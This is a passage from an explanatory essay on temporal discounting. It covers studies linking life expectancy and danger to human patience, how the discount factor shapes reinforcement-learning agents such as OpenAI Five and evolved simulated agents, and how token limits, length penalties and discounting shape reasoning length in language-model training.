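In another experiment, Tunney and Raybould showed 238 people images of either recession or abundance. An earlier study had found that images of recession made people from poor backgrounds less patient and people from wealthy backgrounds more patient, but Tunney and Raybould did not find this pattern either. Their third experiment closely reproduced an earlier finding that imagining future events changes discounting, so their methods can detect the effects of at least some such exercises.

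They also doubt that experiments like these can disprove the underlying theory. A supporter could explain why childhood poverty makes people impatient (they learned to consume whatever was available) or patient (they learned to hoard). The theory is testable only if its supporters specify in advance who will respond to danger and in which direction.

### Are people more patient where lives are longer?

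Surveys give more consistent results than these experiments. In Bulley and Pepper's data, the share of students willing to wait a month for the $3,800 averaged 63% across countries and ranged from 8% to 89%. Students were more willing to wait in countries with higher life expectancy (r = 0.57). After adjusting for national income and region, an extra seven years of life expectancy was associated with an increase of about nine percentage points in the share who chose to wait.

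The students answered only one question, and life expectancy at birth is a poor measure of the risks they faced because it includes deaths in infancy and old age. Most of the students were studying economics or business, and they may have been safer than other people their age.

Lee, DeBruine and Jones (2018), in *Individual-specific mortality is associated with how individuals evaluate future discounting decisions*, gave nine discounting choices to 13,429 online volunteers in 54 countries. They estimated each volunteer's life expectancy from age, sex, country and the year of the test. This estimate is a group average, although the title calls it "individual-specific", and it ignores a person's health and neighbourhood. Volunteers with higher life expectancy were more likely to wait, even after allowing for national income.

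Life expectancy made the most difference when waiting brought a large gain or took little time. At one extreme, volunteers could have $11 tomorrow or $30 after seven days, and only a risk of death above 63% would justify taking the $11. At the other, they could have $34 tomorrow or $35 after 186 days, and a risk of about 3% would justify taking the $34. If people were responding to the actual risk of death, life expectancy should matter more for the long delay. The opposite result suggests that people in countries with shorter lives have other reasons to want money quickly, such as an urgent need for cash or doubts about being paid. The evidence is not conclusive, because few people anywhere may want to wait six months for an extra dollar, which leaves little room for differences between countries.

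The most thorough comparison is *Life Expectancy, Age, and Patience* (Sunde, Falk and Hermle, 2026), which uses data on about 80,000 people in 76 countries. It measures patience by combining people's choices between €100 today and a larger sum in 12 months with their own ratings of how willing they are to give something up now for a later benefit.

Countries differ in many ways besides life expectancy, so Sunde and colleagues compare people of different ages and sexes within each country. For example, the gap in remaining years of life between a 20-year-old and a 50-year-old differs between the United States and South Africa. If remaining life affects patience, the gap in patience between the two ages should also vary between countries.

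They found that ten more years of remaining life are associated with 0.16 standard deviations more patience. This hardly changed when they controlled for education, income, and the economic growth and political violence that people had lived through. Of the five other preferences they tested, including risk-taking, altruism and trust, only the willingness to return favours was related to remaining life, and more weakly than patience was.

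Patience fell steadily with age before adjusting for remaining life, but after the adjustment it rose until about 60 and then levelled off or fell slightly. Studies that use age as a substitute for life expectancy therefore mix two opposite patterns, which may be why they disagree about whether older people are more patient.

The direct effect of mortality should be very small here too. If the hazard is constant and a person's remaining life expectancy rises from 40 to 50 years, the annual risk of death falls from about 2.5% to 2%. This lowers the sum needed next year in place of €100 by only about 50 cents, a change that would be hard to detect in a survey. Either people respond to life expectancy much more strongly than the risk of death justifies, or something else affects both life expectancy and patience. Sunde and colleagues surveyed each person only once and do not claim to show causation.

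Economic conditions could explain some of the differences between countries. Across 61 countries, Ruggeri and colleagues found that high inflation, greater inequality and worse financial conditions were associated with extreme or inconsistent choices about the future. When prices rise quickly, a fixed sum buys less after a delay, so people have good reason to take it early. Bulley and Pepper and Lee and colleagues all adjusted for national income, but neither study adjusted for inflation. Economic differences between countries are less of a problem for Sunde and colleagues, because their survey told people to assume that prices would stay the same and they compared people within countries.

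Life expectancy also combines dangers that may have different effects. Ellis, Reid and Kramer (2024), in *Two tiers, not one*, review evidence on growth and reproduction from small-scale societies, comparisons between and within countries, and natural experiments. They distinguish a shortage of energy from signs of death in a person's surroundings. Harsh conditions that include both tend to delay puberty but lead people to have more children and to have them faster. They attribute the delay to the shortage of energy and the faster reproduction to the signs of death.

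Hunger and violence can both shorten lives while having opposite effects on development, so researchers who combine them into a single measure of harshness may miss both effects. Ellis and colleagues did not study discounting, so their results do not show that hunger makes people patient.

### Does impatience shorten lives?

Patience and long life could also go together because patient people take better care of their health. Boyle and colleagues measured discounting in their 406 older participants and then followed them for up to five years. The most impatient were about twice as likely to die as the most patient, allowing for age, sex and education. Allowing for cognitive test scores, or for smoking, high blood pressure, diabetes and vascular disease, changed the result little.

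Discounting was tested first, but this does not prove that impatience causes early death. An undetected illness might have made some people impatient before it killed them, or they might have sensed that they had little time left. Boyle and colleagues suspect that disease is involved, as either a result or a cause of poor decisions. Lu and colleagues found that older people in poorer health felt older and discounted more steeply. The U-shaped relationship between age and discounting was also clearer when the researchers used how old people felt physically instead of their actual age.

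Bulley and Pepper point out that cause and effect could run in both directions. If danger makes people impatient, they may neglect their health, which shortens their lives and makes them more impatient still. Using national life tables reduces this problem, because one person's choices hardly affect a country's average, but doesn't remove it, because life expectancy falls if many people neglect their health.

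Early deaths among impatient people can also hide the effect of danger. Sunde and colleagues found that patience fell as remaining life got shorter, but rose again among people with very few years left. They reproduced this pattern in a simulation in which patient people were more likely to survive and so made up a larger share of the oldest groups. Very old people could therefore appear fairly patient in a survey even if each had become less patient as death approached.

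### Does a longer life change preferences or only plans?

A sudden change in the risk of death is a better test if the people affected did nothing to cause it. Economists have used such changes to study investment. Sunde and colleagues cite Seema Jayachandran and Adriana Lleras-Muney's work on declining maternal mortality, and Emily Oster and colleagues' work on limited life expectancy, as evidence that health is linked to forward-looking behaviour such as staying in education.

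But people who expect to live longer have reason to invest more even if their time preference stays the same. Suppose a training course costs $10,000 and raises earnings by $1,000 a year, and a student values future money as much as present money. The student would lose $2,000 on the course over eight more years of work but gain $10,000 over 20, so a student who expects the longer career has reason to take it.

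Sunde and colleagues found that each additional year of remaining life was associated with a 1.2 percentage point higher chance that a person had saved money in the past year. But saving is also a flawed measure of patience, because someone who expects a longer retirement needs more savings, however patient they are.

The distinction is clearest when the danger is far in the future. Suppose a 20-year-old learns that they have an inherited disease that usually begins in middle age. They have less reason to start long professional training, but their chance of being alive next year is almost unchanged. If the news also makes them prefer $100 today to $110 in a year, the risk of death cannot explain the change. They may have become less patient, or they may want to spend more while they are healthy. Researchers measuring time preference should therefore offer payments after delays short enough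 that the danger hardly affects the chance of collecting them.

In *Does higher perceived risk of morbidity and mortality decrease risk-taking?*, Boon-Falleur, Dormont and Chevallier (2022) measured patience directly, using a survey of 3,353 adults in France in June 2020, shortly after the first COVID-19 lockdown. Respondents made choices between money today and money in 12 months. They also estimated their chances of catching the virus, becoming very ill and dying from it, on a scale from 1% to 25%.

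A trait such as anxiety might affect both perceived risk and patience, so a simple comparison of the two could mislead. Boon-Falleur and colleagues therefore used only the part of perceived risk that varied with COVID-19 death rates in 96 local areas. They argued that chance events, such as a large early outbreak in eastern France, had mostly determined where the virus spread, and that local death rates should therefore be unrelated to personality.

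The study found that perceived risk made people less patient, but only when that risk was high. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparisons between countries, but it depends on the assumption that local deaths affected patience only through perceived risk. A severe local outbreak might also have cost people income or made them worry about their jobs, and either could make money today more attractive.

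The risk that people reported was also large enough to affect their choices without any change in time preference. The high-risk group's average answer was 25%, the top of the scale, so everyone in it must have answered 25% to all three questions. If they meant a 25% chance of catching the virus and a 25% chance of dying if they did, their risk of death was about 6%, which would justify asking for €107 next year in place of €100 today. If they meant a 25% chance of dying overall, it would justify asking for €133. An answer of 1% justifies no more than about €101, so it is not surprising that only high perceived risk had a noticeable effect.

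Evidence from natural disasters is harder to interpret because a disaster that kills people also destroys homes and savings, and someone who needs shelter this week has good reason to take a smaller payment now instead of a larger one later. Bulley and Pepper cite studies that link disasters, violence and other signs of death to a preference for immediate rewards, and Boon-Falleur and colleagues cite a similar finding about people who have lost someone close to them. To isolate the effect of danger, researchers would have to compare people who lost similar amounts of property but had different exposure to death.

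### Death, danger or unreliable rewards?

Pepper and Nettle (2017) argue in *The behavioural constellation of deprivation* that people of lower socioeconomic status have less control over whether they will ever receive a delayed reward, and so have more reason to focus on the present. They use the risk of death as an illustration, but their hypothesis covers any collection risk, meaning any risk that a person will never receive the reward.

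Collection risk in this broad sense can explain much more discounting than death can. A student who thinks that more than about one payment in ten will fail to arrive would prefer $3,400 this month to $3,800 next month, and that belief is plausible where promises are unreliable. But collection risk is unlikely to explain everything. It would account for the discounting over a year in the 53 countries only if people expected about half of all payments to fail. The hardship of going without money in the meantime, which Mell and colleagues emphasise, probably explains part of the rest.

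It is less clear whether danger also acts as a cue that makes people generally more impatient. The surveys are consistent with this, but the experiments that remind people of death have not produced a reliable effect in either direction. Reading one article may have too little influence compared with years of living in a dangerous place.

If such a cue exists, people do not seem to turn it into an accurate estimate of their own risk. PsyPost's *People who are more likely to die seem to care less about the future* describes research that used the kind of medical data insurers use to rate participants' risk of death. Participants at higher risk were more impulsive and less concerned about future consequences. Participants' own estimates of how long they would live were related to similar traits but did not correlate with the ratings. Those estimates were also related to harsh or chaotic childhoods,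 so they may reflect past experience more than present danger.

Of the three explanations, collection risk in the broad sense fits the evidence best, provided it is combined with what is lost by waiting. The risk of death adds little to the discounting of most young and middle-aged people. It matters more in old age, or when people believe they face an immediate threat.

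## Do reinforcement-learning agents learn the horizon their training sets?

A designer sets a trained agent's discount factor in code, whereas researchers can only estimate how steeply a pigeon or a person discounts the future. We can therefore ask whether the agent looks as far ahead as its discount factor rewards it for looking. Often it doesn't need to, or does worse if it tries. How far ahead it looks also depends on what the task demands, how well the agent can predict, and whether smaller rewards along the way already guide it toward good long-term behavior.

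### From steps to seconds

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play the video game Dota 2 and changed the system's horizon several times. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes. The game runs at 30 frames per second and the system acted on every fourth frame, so a step lasted 0.133 seconds and a game took about 20,000 steps.

OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during a training run, and gave the half-lives as 46 seconds and five minutes. Both figures are correct. A reward loses half its weight over 346 steps (46 seconds) when γ is 0.998, and over 2,310 steps (308 seconds) when γ is 0.9997. Raising γ by less than 0.2% made the half-life almost seven times as long.

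Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the horizon as the length of a step divided by 1 − γ, which is the expected number of steps from the first section converted to seconds. The table gives both measures for four values of γ from the project.

| γ | Where OpenAI used it | Horizon | Half-life | Weight of a reward 45 minutes away |
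|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | Start of the 2018 run | 67 seconds | 46 seconds | practically 0 |
| 0.9993 | Starting point of a later experiment on horizons | 3 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 0.00003% |
| 0.9997 | Later in the 2018 run | 7.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 0.2% |
| 0.99984 | Final system, 2019 | 14 minutes | 9.7 minutes | 4% |

These horizons were long for their time. OpenAI compared them with the longest half-lives in the papers that introduced two standard algorithms, which were 0.5 seconds for PPO and 4.4 seconds for Rainbow.

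A horizon in seconds also depends on step length, so an agent that acted half as often would need a γ of 0.996 instead of 0.998 to keep the same 46-second half-life.

### What did a longer horizon change?

Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent with a three-minute horizon and continued training it with various horizons. Agents with longer horizons won more often against the original agent, up to the longest horizons tested (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains shrank. The researchers conclude that the training method could learn from consequences that far ahead.

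The horizon in the objective therefore affected what the agents learned. The experiment measured how often they won, and did not offer them a choice between earlier and later rewards. However, a second agent that OpenAI later trained from scratch with a horizon of at most 6 minutes won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five, which had a horizon of 14 minutes. Berner and colleagues therefore regard the increase from 6 to 14 minutes as unimportant.

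With a horizon of three minutes, victory has almost no weight at the start of a 45-minute game. The agent could still learn to win because the designers also rewarded it for earlier steps that usually helped it win, such as collecting resources and killing opponents. In a simpler one-on-one version of the game, OpenAI tried basing rewards only on wins and losses. The agent learned about ten times more slowly and reached a semi-professional level, below that of the best agent trained with the extra rewards.

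An agent's long-term success is therefore weak evidence that it plans far ahead. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for plans more directly. They trained small additional networks, called decoders, to predict future events, such as which building a player would attack, from the system's internal state. The decoders could often predict these events 30 to 90 seconds ahead, and they could predict further ahead from later versions of the system.

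That is far less than the 14 minutes in the objective, but the two numbers measure different things. The decoders learned from labels that faded with a horizon of 120 seconds. An event 90 seconds away had a label of 0.47. One five minutes away had a label of 0.08, close to the zero given to events that would never happen, so the method would probably have missed plans that far ahead. The decoders also predicted the enemy's attacks, which OpenAI Five did not choose. Their success therefore shows that the system held information about the future, but not how much it valued the future.

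The training method used much shorter stretches of time. Raiman and colleagues note that each update traced errors back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play, and that the system learned from 34-second pieces of games. An estimate of later reward at the end of each piece accounted for the rest of the game, as it did for the hopping robot that trained in short episodes.

OpenAI Five's style of play gives mixed evidence about its horizon. OpenAI saw it give up gold to gather its players and attack towers, and took this as a sign of a long horizon. But Berner and colleagues report that the final system used items and slow-recharging abilities more readily than people, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. This could reflect impatience, or people may save too much, since the system beat the world champions. Testing whether versions with a shorter horizon used these abilities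 even sooner would help distinguish the two explanations.

### How far ahead does the task require an agent to look?

Two agents with very different discount factors can behave identically if the task never requires a choice between near and distant rewards. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines a task's "effective planning window" as the smallest number of steps an agent must look ahead for all its choices to be optimal. If that number is ten, an agent that considers the next thousand steps may do no better than one that considers only ten.

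*Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling across Data Uncertainty* (2026) considers a controller that has perfect forecasts and decides when a battery stores and sells electricity. Profit rises as the controller looks further ahead, up to a point beyond which more information adds nothing. The paper distinguishes this point from the best horizon when forecasts are uncertain. An experimenter who wants to measure an agent's patience therefore needs a task in which distant consequences would change the best choice.

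Some agents also have a search depth, the number of steps they simulate before acting. A designer can change it after training without changing γ. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a control agent that simulates several short action sequences, acts, and then replans from what it observes. Increasing only the search depth did not always help, because errors accumulate over the simulated steps. *HaM-World* estimates that this kind of control depends on accurate predictions over roughly 3 to 12 steps.

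How far ahead an agent searches can differ widely from how far ahead it values reward. An agent that simulates five steps can still give weight to distant rewards if it adds an estimate of all later reward to the end of each simulation.

### Why can a shorter horizon earn more?

An agent with a poor model of the world can earn more by planning as if it were less patient than it is. Suppose an agent with a true discount factor of 0.99 can take 5 points now or follow one of ten roads. Each road takes 20 steps, then gives 10 points with a probability of 30% and nothing otherwise. A road is worth 0.99^20 × 3, or about 2.5 points, so the agent should take the 5 points.

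But the agent estimates these odds from only two tries of each road and treats the estimates as exact. There is a 61% chance that at least one road gave a reward both times, in which case the agent values that road at 8.2 points and follows it, although it is worth only 2.5. Otherwise, the best road seems to be worth at most 4.1, so the agent takes the 5 points. On average it earns 0.61 × 2.5 + 0.39 × 5, or about 3.4 points.

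If the agent instead plans with a discount factor of 0.95, even a road that seems certain to yield its reward is worth only 3.6 points, so the agent always takes the 5 points. It therefore earns more, measured with its true discount factor, than it would if it planned with that factor.

With 1,000 tries on each road, the impatient agent's advantage disappears, because the patient agent would almost never mistake a bad road for a good one. If one road really gave a reward 90% of the time, the patient agent would find it and earn 7.4 points, while the impatient agent would still take 5. The best planning horizon therefore gets longer as the agent collects more data.

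According to *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024), Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that planning with a discount factor below the true one often gives a better policy, especially when the agent has little data. Their explanation is that fewer policies could be optimal under a shorter horizon, so the agent is less likely to pick one that only looks good by luck. *POMRL* (2022) shows the same pattern for learners with 5, 10, 20 or 50 samples per task. With more samples, the learners planned better and the best discount factor was higher.

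Statisticians call a deliberate restriction that stops a model from fitting noise regularisation. Rathnam and colleagues connect this use of discounting to termination. If the true discount factor is γ and the agent plans with a lower one, γp, it plans as if each step carried an extra chance of ending

ε = (γ − γp)/γ

In the example, ε is (0.99 − 0.95)/0.99, or about 4%. The agent does better when it acts as if it faced a danger that does not exist.

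Lowering the discount factor can also be equivalent to imagining a danger other than death. Rathnam and colleagues prove that, in a task without end, it gives an agent the same best policy as believing that each step carries a chance ε of being moved to a random state. The probabilities of landing in each state must not depend on where the agent was or what it did. What happens after such a move then adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it does not affect their ranking. In this view, a low discount factor amounts to a belief that actions make less difference than estimated from the data.

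Lowering the discount factor adds too little caution about actions the agent has rarely tried. Rathnam and colleagues show that it is equivalent to adding imaginary observations in proportion to the real ones. In the example, the agent adds 4 imaginary observations for every 95 real ones. An action it has tried 950 times gets 40, while one it has tried 19 times gets fewer than one, even though the agent knows much less about the second action. In their experiments, adding the same number of imaginary observations for every action worked better than lowering the discount factor.

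*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also found that a lower discount factor can significantly improve what agents learn from limited data. In small tasks, lowering the discount factor helped more when the data covered the states more evenly, which fits Rathnam and colleagues' analysis.

Scarce data is therefore another reason, besides mathematical convenience, for a designer to choose a low discount factor. The designer may still score the finished agent on its total reward over a much longer period.

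### Have simulated deaths produced shorter horizons?

In all of these examples, a designer chose the discount factor. To test the evolutionary argument, researchers would have to let the discount factor evolve in populations with different death rates.

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) describes a simulation that comes close to testing this. About 130 to 150 agents move around a flat world and gain energy by eating. The chance of dying rises with age and hunger, and well-fed agents are more likely to reproduce. Each agent inherits from its parent, with small mutations, how rewarding it finds eating and moving, but has to learn from scratch how to obtain those rewards.

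After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, eating had become rewarding in all five standard runs. Moving became slightly unpleasant in three of them, which saves energy. In the other two, moving became strongly rewarding, perhaps because this pushes newborn agents to explore before they find food.

Agents lived for about 6,300 steps on average in the standard world, 5,700 in a larger world with sparser food, and 121,000 in a small world with plentiful food. But every agent had a discount factor of 0.999, which corresponds to a horizon of 1,000 steps. At a constant hazard, the average lifetimes in the standard and small worlds would correspond to discount factors of about 0.9998 and 0.99999. Kanagawa and Doya neither let the discount factor evolve nor measured patience, so their simulation did not test whether higher death rates produce shorter horizons.

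Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added predators and let prey inherit how rewarding or unpleasant they found the sight of one. Prey evolved stronger fear on average when predators could catch them more easily. But in two of the five standard runs, most prey came to find the sight of predators rewarding, and these populations also evolved a strong attraction to other prey. The discount factor was again 0.999 throughout, so this simulation does not show whether agents learn the horizon their training sets either.

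Selection could also respond to danger through inherited fear. Kanagawa and Doya point out that an individual cannot learn from its own death. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the same network goes on learning after an episode ends, so it can discover which actions end episodes early. A simulated animal that dies learns nothing more, and its offspring do not inherit what it learned. Inherited fear helps by making a predator unpleasant before it attacks. An agent with a short horizon can then avoid a distant danger because approaching it feels bad now, much as the extra rewards in Dota 2 made up for the low weight of victory.

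Harm alone was not enough to produce fear. In a version with pits instead of predators, an agent that fell in lost 10 units of energy, as much as it gained from ten pieces of food. The sight of a pit still became rewarding in all five runs in which the population survived, probably because uneaten food collected around the pits.

Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2007), in *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, evolved both the reward functions of small robots and the metaparameters of reinforcement learning, which are settings that include the discount factor. Robots with more energy were more likely to reproduce. They compared this method with evolution in which a central program selects the parents, but this comparison does not show how the death rate affects patience.

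The 2012 annual report of a research unit at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology in Japan describes a simulation in which agents evolved, over 50 generations, a discount factor that varied with their location. The researchers compared them with agents that used one discount factor everywhere. Selection can therefore shape discounting in artificial agents, but researchers would have to repeat such an experiment at several death rates to learn whether danger shortens the agents' horizons.

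The result would be hard to interpret because, as in the models of natural selection, a rise in mortality may leave the favoured discount rate unchanged, depending on how crowding limits the population. In Kanagawa and Doya's worlds, extra deaths would leave more food for the survivors, which would raise births and reduce deaths from hunger. The range of death rates is also limited, because populations easily die out. When Kanagawa and Doya increased the energy that agents used at rest by half, 3 in 10 populations went extinct, and when they doubled it, 9 in 10 did.

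Early death also leaves less time to learn. Agents in the standard world updated their behaviour every 1,024 steps, so an agent with an average lifespan updated about six times. If a shorter horizon evolved in a deadlier world, the cause might be lack of experience, as with the ten roads, rather than the risk of dying before a reward arrives. An experimenter could separate the two by giving short-lived and long-lived agents the same amount of practice before exposing them to different death rates.

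## Which hazards and time costs does language-model training impose?

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. When developers train it by reinforcement learning, each token is a step, and the state is the prompt plus the text written so far. The episode ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches a length limit. A program then checks the answer, for example by running tests on code, and often gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1, so a correct answer earns the same reward however many tokens it takes.

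A per-token discount factor of 0.99, a common textbook value, would halve a reward for every 69 tokens of delay, or about 50 English words. A correct answer after 1,000 tokens would keep only 0.004% of its reward.

Even with γ = 1, time usually still matters, because developers limit the number of tokens or reduce the reward for using more of them. The end of an episode also differs from death, because the model decides when to finish and must finish to receive a reward. It risks running out of tokens before it has an answer.

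The table shows the reward for an answer under seven rules, depending on how many tokens the model has used. Before any adjustment, a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer is worth 0. The numbers are illustrative, but developers have used rules of each kind.

| Rule | Correct after 1,000 | Correct after 3,000 | Correct after 7,000 | Correct after 9,000 | Wrong after 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
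| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000, equally likely | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Same limits, with longer ones more likely | 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine curve that reaches zero at 8,000 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Free up to 4,000, then exponential decay | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Discount factor of 0.9999 per token | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0 |
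| Cost of 0.00005 per token | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.35 |

In every row but the last, the weight on a correct answer is also the probability that some random token limit would not have cut the response off. A discount factor of 0.9999 per token, for example, has the same effect on average as a 0.01% chance of being stopped after each token. The last row has no such interpretation, because the penalty for tokens applies even when the answer is wrong.

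### Fixed, shared and random limits

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical fixed limit, under which a run that uses up its token budget ends with no reward for correctness. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, a method that also gives zero reward beyond a limit and tightens the limit in successive rounds of training.

Token limits usually act as terminations rather than truncations. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all methods learn from the reward an episode earned, without estimating what would have followed a cutoff. A response cut off one sentence before the right answer therefore gets the same reward as one that was nowhere near it.

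Some interruptions carry no hazard. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek pauses unfinished answers whenever it has enough data to update the model, saves their progress, and lets the updated model continue from the same token. But short answers finish first and dominate the early training batches, which could teach the model to be too brief even when nothing in the reward favours brevity. DeepSeek discards some of the short answers to prevent this.

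A fixed limit can also make answers much shorter than the limit, because a model does not know in advance how long a solution will take. Suppose the limit is 8,000 tokens, and one approach solves 70% of problems and always fits. Another would solve 90% with no limit, but 30% of its attempts run over, whether or not they were on the right track. The second approach therefore solves only 63% of problems within the limit, so training favours the first.

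In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), several problems share one token limit, for example 5,120 tokens for three problems. There is no penalty per token, but a long answer to the first problem leaves less room for the third. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) calculates this loss. If a wordy style finishes two problems and a concise one finishes all three, and the model has a 60% chance of solving the third, wordiness lowers the expected average reward per problem by 0.6/3, or 0.2. A pigeon waiting for one meal loses out in the same way because it cannot look for the next. Extra reasoning is still worthwhile if it gains more on one problem than it loses on the others.

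If developers draw the limit at random, the weight on a correct answer is the share of limits that the model has not yet passed. In *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models this way because a busy online service may want to interrupt a model and take its best answer so far. They used limits of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, either equally likely or with probabilities proportional to their length. The second and third rows of the table show these two distributions.

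They let the model think for up to 8,000 tokens, checked what it would have answered at each of the four points, and weighted the four scores by the probabilities of the limits. This gives the same average as stopping the model at random would, but with less random error, just as discounting does compared with real termination.

If a model's token limit is equally likely to be 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000, the hazard rises from one limit to the next. The model has a 25% chance of being stopped at 2,000 tokens. If it reaches the later limits, the chance is 33% at 4,000, 50% at 6,000 and 100% at 8,000. A model trained with these limits should therefore become less patient as it continues, whereas an animal that is unsure how dangerous its surroundings are should become more patient the longer it survives.

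Qi and colleagues trained a small model on about 40,000 mathematics problems and compared their method with GRPO, a standard algorithm that samples several answers to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average. Their models were more accurate at every token budget, but so was a version trained only with the 8,000-token limit, so much of the gain came from other changes to the algorithm. A separate test of the random limits used the version that favours longer ones. The model thought for clearly fewer tokens than under GRPO and was more accurate. Two length penalties also shortened its thinking, but they reduced accuracy and made training unstable.

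### Paying by the token

A length penalty reduces the reward by some amount for each token. The penalty matters less when the reward is larger, as does the energy a blackbird uses while it waits beside a bush.

The penalty in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* depends on an effort level from 1 to 100, which the model reads at the start of its instructions. The deduction for an answer with ℓ reasoning tokens is

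min{C, k(b) × ℓ/L}

where b is the effort level, L is a reference length, C is the largest possible deduction and k(b) sets the price. The price falls exponentially as b rises. DeepSeek compares each answer only with others to the same question at the same effort level, so long answers at high effort do not compete with short ones at low effort.

Below the cap, the model should keep thinking until another token would raise its chance of success by no more than the penalty per token. Suppose its chance of solving a problem after ℓ tokens is 1 − e^(−ℓ/5,000), and the penalty is 0.00002 per token. The model should stop after about 11,500 tokens, when it has a 90% chance. With half the penalty, it should stop after about 15,000 tokens, when it has a 95% chance. Each further halving adds about 3,500 tokens, so DeepSeek chose an exponential schedule to make equal steps in effort add roughly equal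 amounts of thinking.

Once the token penalty reaches its cap, further tokens don't increase it, so the penalty gives the model no incentive to cut a very long attempt short.

Raising the effort level from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used roughly two and a half times as many tokens. The gain was largest on the hardest problems. On MathArena Apex, a set of competition problems, the average answer grew from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens and accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, accuracy rose by only 1.3 percentage points. A longer horizon helps only if the task needs one, as with the batteries and video games in the last section.

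The same trained model can therefore be more or less patient, because it has learned to adjust its effort to a stated penalty. Similarly, natural selection can favour responding to signs of danger rather than discounting at a fixed rate. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar arrangement for the Beam model, in which an effort setting controls the token budget and a linear penalty favours the shorter of two equally correct solutions.

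Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed penalties on answer length are hard to tune and do not keep up as a model's reasoning improves. They propose an adaptive penalty called LEASH. Yang and colleagues explain that it rises when answers exceed a target length and falls when they are shorter. *LACONIC* (2026) also adjusts its penalty during training, and kept average answers close to budgets of between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. Because these penalties depend on how much the model writes, nobody could determine their size from the training code alone.

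Other developers penalize only the excess over a limit. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) uses a penalty that is zero up to a threshold and then rises linearly to a maximum. That maximum has a weight of only 0.05 in the total reward, so the penalty is mild. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) multiplies the reward by an exponential discount once the reasoning exceeds a budget, but good answers keep a minimum reward. The budget is based on the model's own shorter good answers to the same request, so harder requests tend to get a larger budget. *HMPO* (2026) uses a cosine curve that falls slowly at first and quickly near the limit, the opposite of hyperbolic discounting, which is steepest at the start.

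### Discounting the reward itself

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) sets γ below 1, so that a correct answer after K reasoning tokens earns γ^K. The reward for correct formatting is not discounted, and the tokens of the final answer are not counted. Discounting the whole response instead lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, by 0.5% to 1%. The model sometimes left out tags that the checking program required, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

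They argue that a γ close enough to 1 shortens answers without making them less accurate. Let p be the share of problems that a strategy solves and L the average number of reasoning tokens in its correct answers. If 1 − γ is small, the average reward is approximately

p × [1 − (1 − γ)L]

As γ approaches 1, the bracket approaches 1 for every strategy, so the most accurate strategy wins. Length matters only between strategies that are equally accurate. Here are the average rewards for three imaginary strategies:

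| Strategy | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 90% with 400 tokens | 0.900 | 0.865 | 0.603 |
| Solves 90% with 300 tokens | 0.900 | 0.873 | 0.667 |
| Solves 85% with 100 tokens | 0.850 | 0.842 | 0.769 |

Without discounting, the first two strategies tie. With γ = 0.9999, the shorter of the two wins. With γ = 0.999, the least accurate strategy wins because it is much shorter. The winner changes at a γ of about 0.9997.

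Ayoub and colleagues prove that if the model has finitely many strategies and answers have a maximum length, there is always a threshold below 1 such that any γ above it favours the shortest of the most accurate strategies. They also derive a bound on how close to 1 the threshold can be, but it gives no practical guidance because it approaches 1 extremely fast as the number of possible states grows, and every possible text is a state. So they chose γ by trial, lowering it until accuracy in training began to fall.

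They trained four models with GRPO, with and without discounting:

| Model | Test | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Tokens without | Tokens with | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 | −22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 | −13% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 | −22% |
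| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 | −37% |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 | −37% |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 | −43% |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 | −33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 | −21% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 | −22% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 | −16% |
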